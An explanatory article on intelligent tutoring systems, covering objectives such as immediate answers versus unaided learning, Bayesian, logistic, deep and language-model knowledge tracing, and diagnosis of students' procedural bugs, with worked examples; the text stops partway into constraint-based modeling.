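# What an AI tutor should optimize: lessons from intelligent tutoring systems

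## What is a tutoring system, and what can it optimize?

An intelligent tutoring system (ITS) is a computer program that teaches one student at a time and gives help while the student is still working on a problem. Researchers began building these systems around 1970 and have since made them for school algebra, college physics, programming and aircraft electronics repair. They have tested many of them in experiments. In the past few years, developers have also built tutors in which a large language model writes the replies. Developers of either kind of tutor have to decide, openly or by default, what counts as success. Success could mean that the student gets the right answer today or that the student can do the work alone next month, and a tutor can do well on one and badly on the other.

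### From frames to a knowledge base

The first teaching programs for classrooms judged final answers. Stanford University's work on computer-assisted instruction (CAI), which Suppes directed with the psychologist Richard Atkinson, began in January 1963, according to *Computer-Assisted Instruction* (Suppes, 1972). *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) traces the form of early classroom systems to the programmed instruction of the time. These systems showed material in short blocks called frames, asked questions often and gave immediate feedback on each answer. A human author had to write every frame and the answers the program would recognize in advance. *CAI Problems and Prospects* (Feurzeig and Papert, 1969) observed that a computer running such drills did not need to be intelligent, "only useful", and then asked whether it could become an intelligent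 artificial teacher.

A year later, *AI in CAI* (Carbonell, 1970) described a working answer called SCHOLAR, a set of programs that did not use frames. SCHOLAR stored a network of facts, concepts and procedures, and generated its own text, questions and answers from it. It also used the network to answer questions the student typed, so either the student or the program could lead the exchange. According to *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, 1997), a few researchers in those years were adopting the human tutor as their model for computer instruction.

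SCHOLAR taught geography. Its entry for Chile listed the country's location, borders, capital and regions, and tagged each fact by importance. The program stored facts separately from its teaching procedures, so Collins (1974), in *Comparison of Two Teaching Strategies in Computer-Assisted Instruction*, could change the teaching method while keeping the facts the same. In the tutorial version, the program asked first, went deeper into a topic while the student answered correctly, and returned on a second pass to whatever the student had missed. In the block version, it showed a set of facts and then asked about them, as programmed instruction did. Collins ran three experiments with eight high-school students in each, making the block version slightly more like the tutorial version each time. The tutorial version produced significantly more learning in the first two experiments and a nonsignificant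 advantage in the third. Most of the difference seemed to come from the second, deeper pass. Letting students ask questions, which Carbonell had presented as a main strength of the new design, contributed only a little. The experiments were small, but the result hints that choosing what to ask may matter more in a tutor than being able to answer students' questions.

### Four parts and two loops

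Designers came to divide an ITS into four parts, and *Design Recommendations for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Sottilare, Graesser and colleagues, 2016) describes this division as generally accepted. The subject model holds the skills and knowledge of the topic, usually along with common student errors. The student model is the program's running estimate of what a particular student knows. A well-known way to update it is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which revises the probability that the student knows each skill after every answer. The teaching module uses both models to choose what to do next. The interface carries the student's typing, clicks or speech to the program, and text and diagrams back to the student.

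*Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) describes a tutor for the programming language LISP that shows how the parts work together. Its subject model is a set of if-then rules that can solve the exercises. In one exercise, the student must write a function that takes a number, such as 8, and returns the list of whole numbers from 1 to 8, built by counting down. The program compares each symbol the student types with the moves its rules allow, and makes no comment as long as the student stays on a workable path. If the student starts the counter at 1, the program displays a message that the starting value has to change with each call, followed by a question about how the function receives that value.

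VanLehn, in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006), argues that systems with very different internals behave in much the same way, and describes that behavior as two loops, one inside the other:

```
Repeat until the course ends:             (outer loop)
    Choose a problem
    Repeat until the problem is solved:   (inner loop)
        Perhaps give a hint
        Student enters a step
        Give feedback on the step
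```

A step is one action by the student that moves the solution forward. In VanLehn's algebra example, the student types three lines, each of which is a step: 2.3x = 23.44 + 19.01, then 2.3x = 42.45, then x = 18.46. A CAI program has only the outer loop. If the student submits 18.45, the program can report that the answer is wrong and offer another try. An ITS receives all three lines, so it can locate the error in the last one and, if its designers have planned for rounding errors, identify it as a rounding error. A later talk, *What does the Interaction Plateau imply for Lifelong Learning Companions?* (VanLehn, 2008), calls the two designs answer-based and step-based tutoring.

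The outer loop can be very simple. In Andes, a physics homework system, students pick problems from a menu. Other tutors follow a fixed sequence, or keep assigning problems from one unit until the student has mastered it. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, which VanLehn called the most widely used ITS in the world at the time, estimates how well the student has mastered each knowledge component (a small skill, fact or rule). It can then choose a problem that uses many components the student has mastered and perhaps two they haven't. The tutor has to infer mastery from the steps the student enters, because it can't observe learning directly.

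### Measuring what a tutor achieves

Experiments on tutors usually report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. If a conventional class averages 70 on a test with an SD of 10, and a class with a tutor averages 73, the effect size is 0.3 SD. Kulik and Fletcher note that if scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 SD lifts a student from the 50th percentile to the 62nd, and a gain of 1 SD to the 84th. The 2 SD gain that Benjamin Bloom claimed for human tutoring in 1984 would lift the same student to the 98th. Reviewers disagree about the smallest effect worth having; the US government's What Works Clearinghouse uses 0.25 SD, while a 2009 review by Slavin and colleagues used 0.20.

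The same formula works on any score, including scores that students earn with the tutor's help. Assisted performance is how well a student does while help is available, and unaided performance is how well the student does later without it. Unaided performance is the usual evidence of learning, so Kulik and Fletcher excluded measurements taken during tutoring from their review.

Researchers have long worried that students can succeed at a task without learning from it. Collins pointed out that a student who reads a frame and then answers a question about it ends up half parroting the text, and cited memory experiments in which people soon forgot what they had recalled that way. The OECD (2026) similarly warns in its *Digital Education Outlook* that succeeding at a task with generative AI does not automatically lead to learning.

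### Atkinson's four ingredients

Before anyone can work out the best way to teach something, four things have to be in place, according to Atkinson (1972), in *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction*:

1. a model of the learning process, which covers the states a student can be in and how each teaching action changes them;
2. a list of the actions the tutor may take;
3. a statement of the objectives;
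4. a scale that assigns costs to the actions and payoffs to the objectives.

Atkinson took the scheme from decision theory and noted that it made instruction a special case of control theory, the mathematics engineers use to control machines. In instruction, the system being controlled is a human learner.

One of Atkinson's two examples shows how much the third ingredient matters. A school has a fixed number of hours on a computer reading program to divide among its first-graders. A formula predicts each child's end-of-year reading score from the hours *t* the child receives: P(t) = α − β·exp(−γt). The three parameters differ from child to child and can be estimated from the first hour of use. Atkinson computed the best division of hours under four objectives and compared each with an equal split.

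| Objective | Predicted class average | Predicted spread (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class average | 15% higher | about 15% wider |
| Smallest differences between children | lower | 12% narrower |
| Most children at grade level | lower | 10% narrower |
| Highest average, with spread no wider than without the program | 8% higher | 6% narrower |

The children, hours and learning model are the same in every row. The school never put these calculations into practice, but they show that an instruction to "maximize learning" is incomplete. Atkinson favored the last row.

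Costs and payoffs are harder to specify. Atkinson thought they were fairly easy to state for a short-term goal such as mastering a reading skill, but "virtually intractable" over the long term. In both examples, Atkinson treated every strategy as having the same cost, so cost did not affect the choice between them. In other cases it can. VanLehn reports that instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed about which steps were correct in Sherlock, a tutor for troubleshooting electronics, because they valued working time and replacement parts differently.

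For the other example, Atkinson ran an experiment in which students spent about two hours learning 84 German words, one word per trial over 336 trials, and took a test on all of them a week later. In one group, the computer picked the words at random. In the second, students chose their own words. In the third, the computer used a learning model to choose them.

That model places each word in one of three states: P if the student knows it permanently, T if the student knows it only temporarily, and U if the student doesn't know it. Studying a T word moves it to P with probability *a*. Studying a U word moves it to P with probability *bc*, moves it to T with probability *(1 − b)c*, and otherwise leaves it in U. An error on another word can move a T word back to U. The student translates both P and T words correctly, so a right answer during practice doesn't show which of the two states the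 word is in. Atkinson assumed that every T word would be forgotten within the week, so he set the program to maximize the number of words in P at the end of the session. On each trial, it picked whichever of the 12 displayed words was most likely to move into P.

During practice, the random group gave the most correct answers and the group taught by the model gave the fewest. A week later, the order had reversed. Students taught by the model translated 79% of the words, those who chose for themselves 58%, and the random group 38%.

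This reversal occurred partly because the model kept picking words that students had not yet mastered, which lowered their practice scores. The experiment therefore does not show that making errors helps students. Still, a designer who compared the three methods by practice scores would have picked the worst one. Atkinson also remarked that the winning strategy's high error rate went against a widely accepted principle of programmed instruction.

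### Two objectives for one tutor

Training gives a large language model an objective before anyone uses it as a tutor. The model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical weights, that takes in text and produces a continuation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers first pre-train the model on a very large amount of data. An algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, until it has learned broad information and a sense of context. Post-training then adapts the model to its use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward outputs that fit people's preferences and penalize those that do not. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward success on tasks that demand factual correctness, such as mathematics and code. Both methods reward the model for its output, so a complete,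 correct and friendly solution to a homework problem can earn full marks under both, whether or not the student could produce that solution alone a week later.

Write *x* for the conversation so far, including the student's latest message, and *y* for the tutor's reply. Let q(x, y) be the quality of the reply as a rater or an answer checker would score it, and let E stand for the expected value, the average over many students and conversations. Then:

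**Answer objective** = E[ q(x, y) ]

For the alternative, let S be the student's score on a later test without help, *t* the hours the student spends with the tutor, and *k* the value of one hour, expressed in test points:

**Learning objective** = E[ S ] − k · E[ t ]

Some writers would subtract the student's pretest score from S. That changes the size of the result but not how two tutors with comparable students rank. The time term matters more, because without it a tutor could always improve its result by adding another hour of practice.

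Here is an invented example. Two tutors teach the same topic to comparable groups for two hours each.

| | Correct during practice, with help | Correct a week later, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 95% | 55% |
| Tutor B | 70% | 68% |

If we use the share of correct practice answers as a proxy for the quality of the replies, tutor A wins on the answer objective, 95 to 70. For the learning objective, we subtract 5 test points per hour, or 10 points for each tutor's two hours. Tutor B then wins with 68 − 10 = 58, against 55 − 10 = 45 for tutor A. If the unaided scores have an SD of 20 points, the 13-point gap is an effect size of 0.65 SD, which puts tutor B's average student at about the 74th percentile of tutor A's group.

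B's lead depends on how heavily the score penalizes time. If B needed five hours to reach the same 68%, its score would fall to 68 − 25 = 43, and A would be slightly ahead again. The learning objective also isn't right for every user. A programmer who wants a bug fixed before lunch has no later test to pass, so the answer objective makes sense for them.

The learning objective is hard to use in practice because a developer can compute q as soon as the reply exists but has to wait a week for S, and never gets it if the student skips the test. Until then, the tutor has to rely on an estimate of what the student knows, as Atkinson's program did when it estimated the chance that a word would move into state P.

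## How do tutoring systems estimate what a student knows?

The learner state is what a student knows, misunderstands and can do unaided at a given moment. The Cognitive Tutors, a family that includes the LISP tutor and the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, estimate this state in two stages from the student's typing and clicks. Model tracing identifies the rule behind each step, and knowledge tracing revises the probability that the student knows that rule.

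### Model tracing

The if-then rules in a Cognitive Tutor's subject model are called production rules, and each one links a goal and a situation to an action. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) gives an example from algebra: if the goal is to solve an equation for X, and the equation has the form aX = b, then divide both sides by a. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a programming tutor with several hundred of these rules, a later version of the LISP tutor.

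Suppose a student clicks on an empty cell in an algebra worksheet and types an expression. The program looks up the goal attached to that cell and generates every action its rules allow for that goal. If the student's entry matches one of these actions, the program assumes that the student used the rule that generated it. If nothing matches, the program rejects the entry and lets the student try again. It generally doesn't look for the misconception behind the error.

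Model tracing gives the program a list of named rules with a right or wrong attempt beside each. It assumes that a student whose entry matches a rule's result used that rule. This assumption is unreliable because a student who types the right expression by imitating the line above gets the same credit as one who worked it out. The second stage therefore treats each attempt as uncertain evidence.

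### Bayesian knowledge tracing

In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a student has either learned a rule or not learned it. Corbett and Anderson adapted the method from Atkinson's work on word learning, but left out the temporary state that Atkinson used for words the student would forget within the week. Each rule has four parameters:

- initial knowledge, the probability that the student already knows the rule before the first problem that needs it;
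- learning, the probability that a student who doesn't know the rule learns it at each opportunity to use it;
- slip, the probability that a student who knows the rule makes a mistake anyway;
- guess, the probability that a student who doesn't know the rule gets the step right anyway.

Developers set these values in advance by fitting the model to the records of earlier students. Let L be the current probability that the student knows the rule. After each attempt, the program first applies Bayes' theorem to get a revised probability P:

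**After a right answer:** P = L(1 − slip) / [ L(1 − slip) + (1 − L) · guess ]

**After a wrong answer:** P = L · slip / [ L · slip + (1 − L)(1 − guess) ]

It then allows for the chance that the student learned the rule while working on the step:

**Learning step:** new L = P + (1 − P) · learning

Take initial knowledge of 0.3, learning of 0.1, slip of 0.1 and guess of 0.2. Before the first problem, the probability of a right answer is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Knowing the rule accounts for 0.27 of that 0.41, so a right answer raises the estimate to 0.27 / 0.41, or 0.66. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34 and brings it to 0.69. Two more right answers give these figures:

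| Right answer | Estimate before | After Bayes' theorem | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Third | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The Cognitive Tutors use a mastery threshold of 0.95, so this student is finished with the rule after three problems. If the student then made a mistake, the estimate would fall to 0.89, and one more right answer would restore it to 0.98.

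The estimate also depends on the order of the answers. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, compare a student who alternates between right and wrong answers on six problems with one who gets the first three wrong and the last three right. A program that only counted correct answers would treat the two alike. With the parameters above, Bayesian knowledge tracing gives a final estimate of 0.30 for the student who alternates and 0.95 for the one who improves.

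If a friend or a chatbot supplies answers, so that a student who doesn't know the rule still gets the step right nine times in ten, guess rises to 0.9. A student who knows the rule is also right nine times in ten, because slip is 0.1, so neither right nor wrong answers are evidence of whether the student knows it. Bayes' theorem leaves the estimate at 0.30, and the learning step alone raises it to 0.37. The estimate climbs by the same amounts whatever the student enters, and it passes 0.95 on the 26th problem. The whole rise comes from the assumption that every problem offers a 10% chance of learning, which may well be false for someone who is copying.

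The problem is worse if the helper supplies the answers while the program's guess parameter is still 0.2. Three copied answers then raise the estimate to 0.98. Corbett and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in high schools, where students at neighboring computers helped each other. They thought the help could be good for learning but acknowledged that it made knowledge tracing less valid.

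### Checking the estimates against unaided tests

Corbett and Anderson first tested whether the model could predict students' accuracy inside the tutor. Across 158 programming steps, predicted and actual accuracy correlated at 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They then revised the rules and let the four parameters vary by rule. In a new group of 25 students, the correlation rose to 0.71 over 203 steps.

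In their other, more demanding check, every student had to keep working until the estimate for every rule reached 0.95, which took between 1 and 49 extra exercises. If the estimates were right, students who needed many exercises should have done as well on the quiz afterward as students who needed few, but they did worse. The correlation between exercises needed and quiz score was −0.52 before the revision and −0.44 after it. Corbett and Anderson pointed out that the quiz used a different coding environment and that study habits could have played a part. They also suspected the model, because it applied the same parameters to every student and so probably moved the weaker ones on too early.

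The next version adjusted the four parameters for each student. Corbett and colleagues report how it did with 25 students who worked through five sections of the course and took three tests:

| Test | Actual score | Predicted score | Correlation across students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 94% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 81% | 89% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 81% | 86% | 0.66 |

The predicted averages were close, though always 5 to 8 points too high. Predictions for individuals were poor on the first test, which was easy and left little variation to predict, and fairly good on the third. Among students who practiced to the threshold, 56% scored at least 90% correct, compared with 24% of those who did only the required exercises. But the first group also did an average of 29 problems beyond the 38 required, so the comparison can't separate the value of the estimates from the value of more practice.

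Corbett and colleagues concluded from follow-up studies that the overestimates arose because some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. For example, the tutor showed a list of skills with check marks beside the mastered ones, so a student could get by with the rule "use an operator that isn't checked off yet." Overestimates were larger for students with weaker factual knowledge of LISP, with a correlation of −0.63. Lack of effort was an unlikely cause, because the students who fell short of their predicted scores spent longer on the test than the others. Forgetting was also unlikely, because the size of the error was unrelated to how long before the test the students had covered the material.

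A later experiment added feedback about that factual knowledge. Students with the extra feedback needed an average of 38.7 problems to reach mastery, compared with 39.8 for students with the standard tutor. On the test that followed, students who had received the extra feedback scored 96% and the others scored 86%. Both groups had met the same mastery threshold, but the estimates did not reflect this ten-point difference in what the students could do alone.

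### Weak points of the model

One difficulty is that quite different parameters can fit the same data. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, works out what the model predicts for a whole class. The share of students who are right after *j* earlier opportunities is

1 − slip − A · (1 − learning)^*j*, where A = (1 − slip − guess)(1 − initial knowledge)

Guess and initial knowledge affect the class curve only through A, so a higher value of one can offset a lower value of the other. With slip at 0.05 and learning at 0.1, setting guess to 0.1 and initial knowledge to 0.51 gives almost the same class curve as setting them to 0.5 and 0.076. But after an individual student's first right answer, the estimated probability that the student knows the skill is 0.92 with the first pair of values and 0.22 with the second.

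Van de Sande shows that the ambiguity disappears when developers fit the model to each student's sequence of answers instead of the class average, provided the sequences contain both right and wrong answers. The guess and slip parameters must also add up to less than 1. If they add up to more than 1, right answers lower the model's estimate of what the student knows. In the example with the helper, they add up to exactly 1 (0.9 + 0.1). Zhang and colleagues capped both parameters at 0.3, which kept the sum to at most 0.6.

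The basic model also doesn't account for forgetting. Only a wrong answer can lower an estimate, so a student who reaches 0.98 in June and does no math all summer is still at 0.98 in September. A common extension, which *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) adopts, adds a fifth parameter for the probability of moving from the learned state back to the unlearned one. The two-state assumption is also optional. The tutor in a Taipei trial, described later, used a continuous learner state instead.

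People also write the list of knowledge components, and they can get it wrong. In an Algebra II tutor lesson on objects thrown into the air, one rule covered writing the formula for height. Errors fell over the first three problems and jumped on the fourth. The first three formulas had the form ax² + bx, while the fourth added a constant, which was a separate skill for students. Another rule covered substituting a time into the formula, which students had to do twice per problem. Error rates tended to be higher the first time than the second, when students could repeat what they had just done. Treating both as one skill gave a learning parameter of 0.44. When Corbett and colleagues separated them, the parameter was 0.22 for recalling the procedure in a new problem and 0.94 for repeating it. With the combined rule, the tutor would have credited students with learning at twice the real rate.

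Finally, someone has to choose the threshold. Students start the next topic unprepared if it is too low, and waste time on skills they already have if it is too high. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that this unneeded practice can reach 58% of all practice in a poorly tuned system. They looked for the right level in records from Rori, a math tutor that 63,000 people in seven African countries have used over WhatsApp. Rori did not use a mastery threshold, so students could finish a ten-question lesson at any level of estimated knowledge. Students whose estimate ended between 0.95 and 0.98 got 69% of the next lesson right, compared with 83% for those who ended at 0.98 or above.

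Much of that gap arises because strong students do well on both lessons. After the researchers adjusted for differences between students and problems, about 4 points remained. Nobody assigned students to different thresholds, so the additional mastery may not have caused even those 4 points. A higher threshold can require little or no extra practice, though. In the worked example, the third right answer takes the estimate past both 0.95 and 0.98, while a threshold of 0.90 would have required one fewer problem.

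School timetables can make the choice matter little in practice. Students used the math tutors for about two class periods a week and had to get through most of the curriculum, so the developers capped the number of problems per section. At their main research site, a Pittsburgh high school, an average of 18% of students mastered every skill in a section before moving on, and the rest moved on because they reached the cap.

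### Logistic and deep models

A different approach drops the hidden state and predicts the next answer directly from a student's record. Performance factors analysis, a widely used version, adds up a score for each knowledge component a question involves:

score = β + γ · (earlier right answers) + ρ · (earlier wrong answers)

The parameter β reflects how easy the component is, and γ and ρ reflect how much each right and wrong answer counts, respectively. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−score), turns the score into a probability. If β = −0.5, γ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1, a student with three right answers and one wrong one has a score of 0.8 and a 69% chance of getting the next question right. Other logistic models add terms for the student's general ability and the question's difficulty, which the basic Bayesian model lacks.

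Deep knowledge tracing, which Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a recurrent neural network that takes in a student's answers one at a time, across all skills. After each answer, the network updates a long list of internal numbers, which it uses to predict the student's answer to any question. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) calculate in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* that the network needs about 250,000 parameters for 50 skills, while Bayesian knowledge tracing needs 200.

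Researchers usually compare such models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Piech and colleagues reported 0.86 for the deep model and 0.67 for the Bayesian model on data from ASSISTments, a math tutor for schools. Khajah and colleagues got 0.73 when they reran the Bayesian model, and they suspected that the original comparison had scored the two models differently. Adding forgetting raised the figure to 0.83, probably because it gives recent answers more weight, which lets the model detect a short slump such as a student losing concentration. The gain probably had little to do with memory over weeks or months. Across four datasets, a Bayesian model with forgetting, student ability and automatic grouping of exercises into skills did about as well as the deep one.

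*When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) made a broader comparison on nine datasets. A logistic model with well-chosen inputs came first on four, deep knowledge tracing came first on five, and the Bayesian models trailed. The deep model did best when there was a lot of data or when the exact order of answers mattered. On one dataset of six million answers, it overtook the logistic model only after training on about a million of them, and its final lead was small, 0.772 to 0.765. Its largest lead was 0.770 to 0.714, on data that included repeated attempts at the same question. More recently, *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing* reported that logistic models beat deep ones on every dataset tested when an algorithm chose their inputs, usually with far fewer parameters.

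A tutor needs accurate probabilities, which a high AUC doesn't guarantee. AUC depends only on how a model ranks answers, so a model could give every student a probability 20 points too high and score just as well. A threshold of 0.95 is meaningful only if students rated at 0.95 are right about 95% of the time. Gervet and colleagues found that even the best models were severely biased on some datasets, and warned that this limits the models' use in deciding what a student does next.

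Deep models also make it hard to say what a student knows. According to *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021), nobody can read a student's level of mastery directly from the network's internal numbers. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) describes a workaround that averages the predicted probabilities over all the questions a student answered on a skill. The paper also notes that in the original deep knowledge tracing model, the predicted chance of success sometimes fell after a right answer, which would be hard to explain to a teacher. Zhang and colleagues say that many working systems, including Rori, keep the Bayesian model despite its weaker predictions because its parameters are easy to interpret and teachers can use its mastery estimates.

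Gervet and colleagues see no reason to pick just one model. A developer could use the most accurate model to choose problems and a transparent one to improve the list of skills. That seems sensible for choosing problems, but a teacher who wants to know why the tutor held a student back would still need an explanation of the opaque model's output.

### Language models as knowledge tracers

A developer whose tutor already uses a language model to write replies might want to use it as the student model too. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, tested this on records from an online learning platform. Each model received a student's earlier answers and had to predict whether the next one would be right. The test covered 1,600 students, with 40 predictions each. Students were right 66.5% of the time, so always predicting a right answer would score 66.5%.

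| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SemKT, the researchers' own specialized model | 72.8% |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 71.8% |
| Llama 1B, with further training on student records | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 66.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% |
| Llama 1B, without further training | 33.5% |

No language model beat the 66.5% baseline without further training. Llama scored very low largely because the researchers counted replies in the wrong format as errors. The researchers estimate that the specialized models would cost less than $2 a year for 100,000 students, and the language models between $1,230 and $24,741.

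This test used only small language models from 2024 and 2025, so we can't infer from the results how a leading model of late 2026 would do. Three of the four researchers also work for Eedi, a math learning platform, and one of the winning models is theirs. The most informative comparison may be between the two versions of Llama. After training on other students' records, a model with a billion parameters came within two points of the best specialized one. The other language models probably lacked information about how students typically answer these questions, which a general ability to do mathematics doesn't supply. The best model beat the baseline by only about six points.

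Language models may be more useful when there is little student data to learn from. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) cites several studies in which language models helped with new students or new questions, because they can use the wording of a question. It cautions that these methods remain opaque and that a language model's explanation of its estimate may be invented.

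### Tracing knowledge in conversation

All of these methods need a sequence of attempts marked right or wrong, each linked to a skill. Unlike a worksheet, a conversation doesn't provide this, because students ask questions back, skip ahead or change the subject, and one reply can involve several skills.

*Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (Scarlatos, Baker and Lan, 2024) used GPT-4o to label complete math dialogues, marking each student reply as right or wrong and tagging it with skills from the Common Core, a set of US school standards. A smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B, was then trained to predict whether the student's next reply would be right. For each skill involved, the method converts the model's relative likelihood of outputting "True" rather than "False" into a probability that the student has mastered the skill. It then averages these probabilities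 to predict the chance of a right reply.

The researchers tested the new method on two sets of dialogues. The first contained 153 conversations between real students and Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor built on GPT-4. On these, the new method reached an AUC of 0.66, while Bayesian knowledge tracing reached 0.53, hardly better than chance. The set had only 623 marked replies spread over 164 skills, far too few to fit the four parameters that Bayesian knowledge tracing needs for each skill. The new method's accuracy was 58.0%, against 57.8% for always predicting the more common outcome. On the second set, which had 2,823 dialogues, the AUCs were 0.77 and 0.64, but a language model had written the students' replies. The new method could not yet run during a live lesson, because GPT-4o had access to the rest of the conversation when it marked each reply.

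In one of the Khanmigo dialogues, a mastery estimate fell because the tutor's next question was harder. The student had to find a point that divides a line segment in a given ratio, and began by correctly working out the segment's length. When the tutor then asked how to use the length to find the point, the estimate for dividing a segment in a ratio dropped from 0.62 to 0.35. The drop was a good prediction, since the student went on to divide by 3 instead of 4, but it makes little sense as an estimate of knowledge, because the student had just given a right answer.

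Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, separate the two. Their language model produces one number for the student's ability, from its relative preference for "GOOD" over "BAD," and another for the difficulty of the tutor's question, from "HARD" over "EASY." The chance of a right reply depends on the gap between them:

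P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(ability − difficulty)))

Training sets the constant α, which controls how sharply the probability changes with the gap. Predictions improved only slightly, from an AUC of 0.649 to 0.653 on conversations between real students and human tutors. The estimated difficulty of each skill correlated at 0.37 with how often students got it wrong. Ability estimates became much steadier, and for the three most common skills they rose consistently with practice.

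This steady rise is weak evidence that the estimates are right, although Huang and colleagues see it as support for the model because theories of learning predict gradual improvement. In their case study, estimated ability climbs from 0.22 to 0.63 while the student answers one question out of five correctly. The student may have been learning from the tutor's guidance, as the researchers suggest. But both dialogue studies checked their models only against later replies in the same conversation, with the tutor still helping. Researchers discovered the overestimates in the LISP studies because students also took a test alone.

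## Can a tutor find out why a student is wrong, and does it help?

After a wrong answer, knowledge tracing lowers its estimate of the probability that the student knows a rule, but it doesn't record what the student did instead. Brown and Burton wanted a program that could explain why a student makes a mistake (*Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, 1978). Their system, BUGGY, treats a wrong answer as the correct result of a faulty procedure. They called the fault a bug.

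### Errors as faulty procedures

A common bug in subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger one in every column, whichever is on top. Given 62 − 38, a student with this bug works out 8 − 2 = 6 in the ones column and 6 − 3 = 3 in the tens column, and writes 36. The right answer is 24. Given 62 − 31, the same student gets the right answer, 31, because neither column needs borrowing. The second problem therefore can't show whether a student has the bug, and a tutor that counted the answer as evidence of skill would be misled.

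This kind of diagnosis predicts the exact digits the student will write. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) accept a bug only if it reproduces a student's answers to an entire test, so a match is unlikely to be chance. They exclude slips, in which students do something they did not intend. The programs BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY analyzed thousands of students' work, and by the end of 1979 the catalog of observed subtraction bugs had reached 89.

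To tell which bug a student has, a tutor needs problems on which the possible bugs lead to different answers. The table shows the answers a student would write with each of four of the bugs listed in Nicolson (1992), *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*.

| Problem | No bug | Smaller from larger | Treats 0 − n as n | Treats 0 − n as 0 | Borrows but doesn't reduce the next digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
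| 62 − 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 62 − 38 | 24 | 36 | 24 | 24 | 34 |
| 50 − 27 | 23 | 37 | 37 | 30 | 33 |
| 620 − 381 | 239 | 361 | 241 | 240 | 349 |

Suppose the five possibilities are equally likely. After 62 − 31, all five remain. After 62 − 38, three remain if the student writes 24, and one remains if the student writes any other answer in the row, for an average of 2.2. The average for 50 − 27 is 1.4. The last problem, which is longer, separates all five, but its length also gives the student more chances to slip, so a careful tutor would confirm the result with another problem.

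In *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues applied similar reasoning to arithmetic with negative numbers. Their network of error types could classify a student's mistakes on an ordinary test, and they also used it to develop a test that adapts to the student.

The method depends on the catalog of bugs. Brown and VanLehn, in *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs*, call the catalog "ad hoc (by design!)" because they described bugs in the most open-ended language they could find. A student can also have several bugs at once, and 89 bugs make 3,916 possible pairs. Some bugs may come from the tutor itself. The most common subtraction error in Nicolson's records was to subtract the tens digits when the child should have taken 1 from the top digit to borrow, and this error seemed to occur only on the computer.

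### Repair theory and unstable bugs

Brown and VanLehn proposed repair theory to explain why students have the bugs in the catalog and not others. In this theory, a student who knows only part of a procedure follows it until it calls for something that seems impossible, which is called an impasse. An ordinary computer program would stop there, but a student usually improvises a repair and carries on.

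A student who never learned how to borrow when the next digit is zero gets stuck on 506 − 208, which equals 298. The ones column needs a ten, but the student can't reduce the 0 by one. One repair is to skip the reduction and add ten to the 6 anyway. The columns then give 16 − 8 = 8, 0 − 0 = 0 and 5 − 2 = 3, so the student writes 308. Another repair is to pass over the zero and reduce the 5 instead, which gives 208. According to the theory, students also reject repairs that look wrong to them, such as one that leaves a blank in the middle of the answer, so some conceivable bugs never appear.

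Brown and VanLehn tested the theory by deleting rules from a correct subtraction procedure and applying every permitted repair. This produced 33 procedures. Twenty-one were known bugs, 10 were bugs nobody had observed yet, one was a correct way to subtract, and one was an absurd procedure in which the student borrows perfectly but only ever works on the ones column. Three months earlier, only 16 of the 33 had been known bugs, so some of the theory's predictions had since come true. But the theory accounted for less than a quarter of the 89 bugs in the catalog, which they acknowledged was a severe shortfall.

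Many bugs also don't last from one test to the next. Brown and VanLehn describe "bug migration", in which a student has one bug on one test and a different bug on another a few days later. They saw students move in both directions between the two bugs in the 506 − 208 example. They tentatively suggest that these students meet the same impasse each time and repair it differently.

If that is right, a lesson aimed at the bug a student shows on Monday may no longer fit by Thursday. On both days, though, the student doesn't know how to borrow across a zero, and a tutor could teach that without knowing which repair the student used.

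### Checking solutions against constraints

Constraint-based modeling, which the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed in the early 1990s, needs no catalog of bugs. Each constraint pairs a condition for when it applies with a condition that the solution must then meet. A subtraction constraint could be that if the top digit in a column is smaller than the bottom digit, the solution must take one from the next column to the left.

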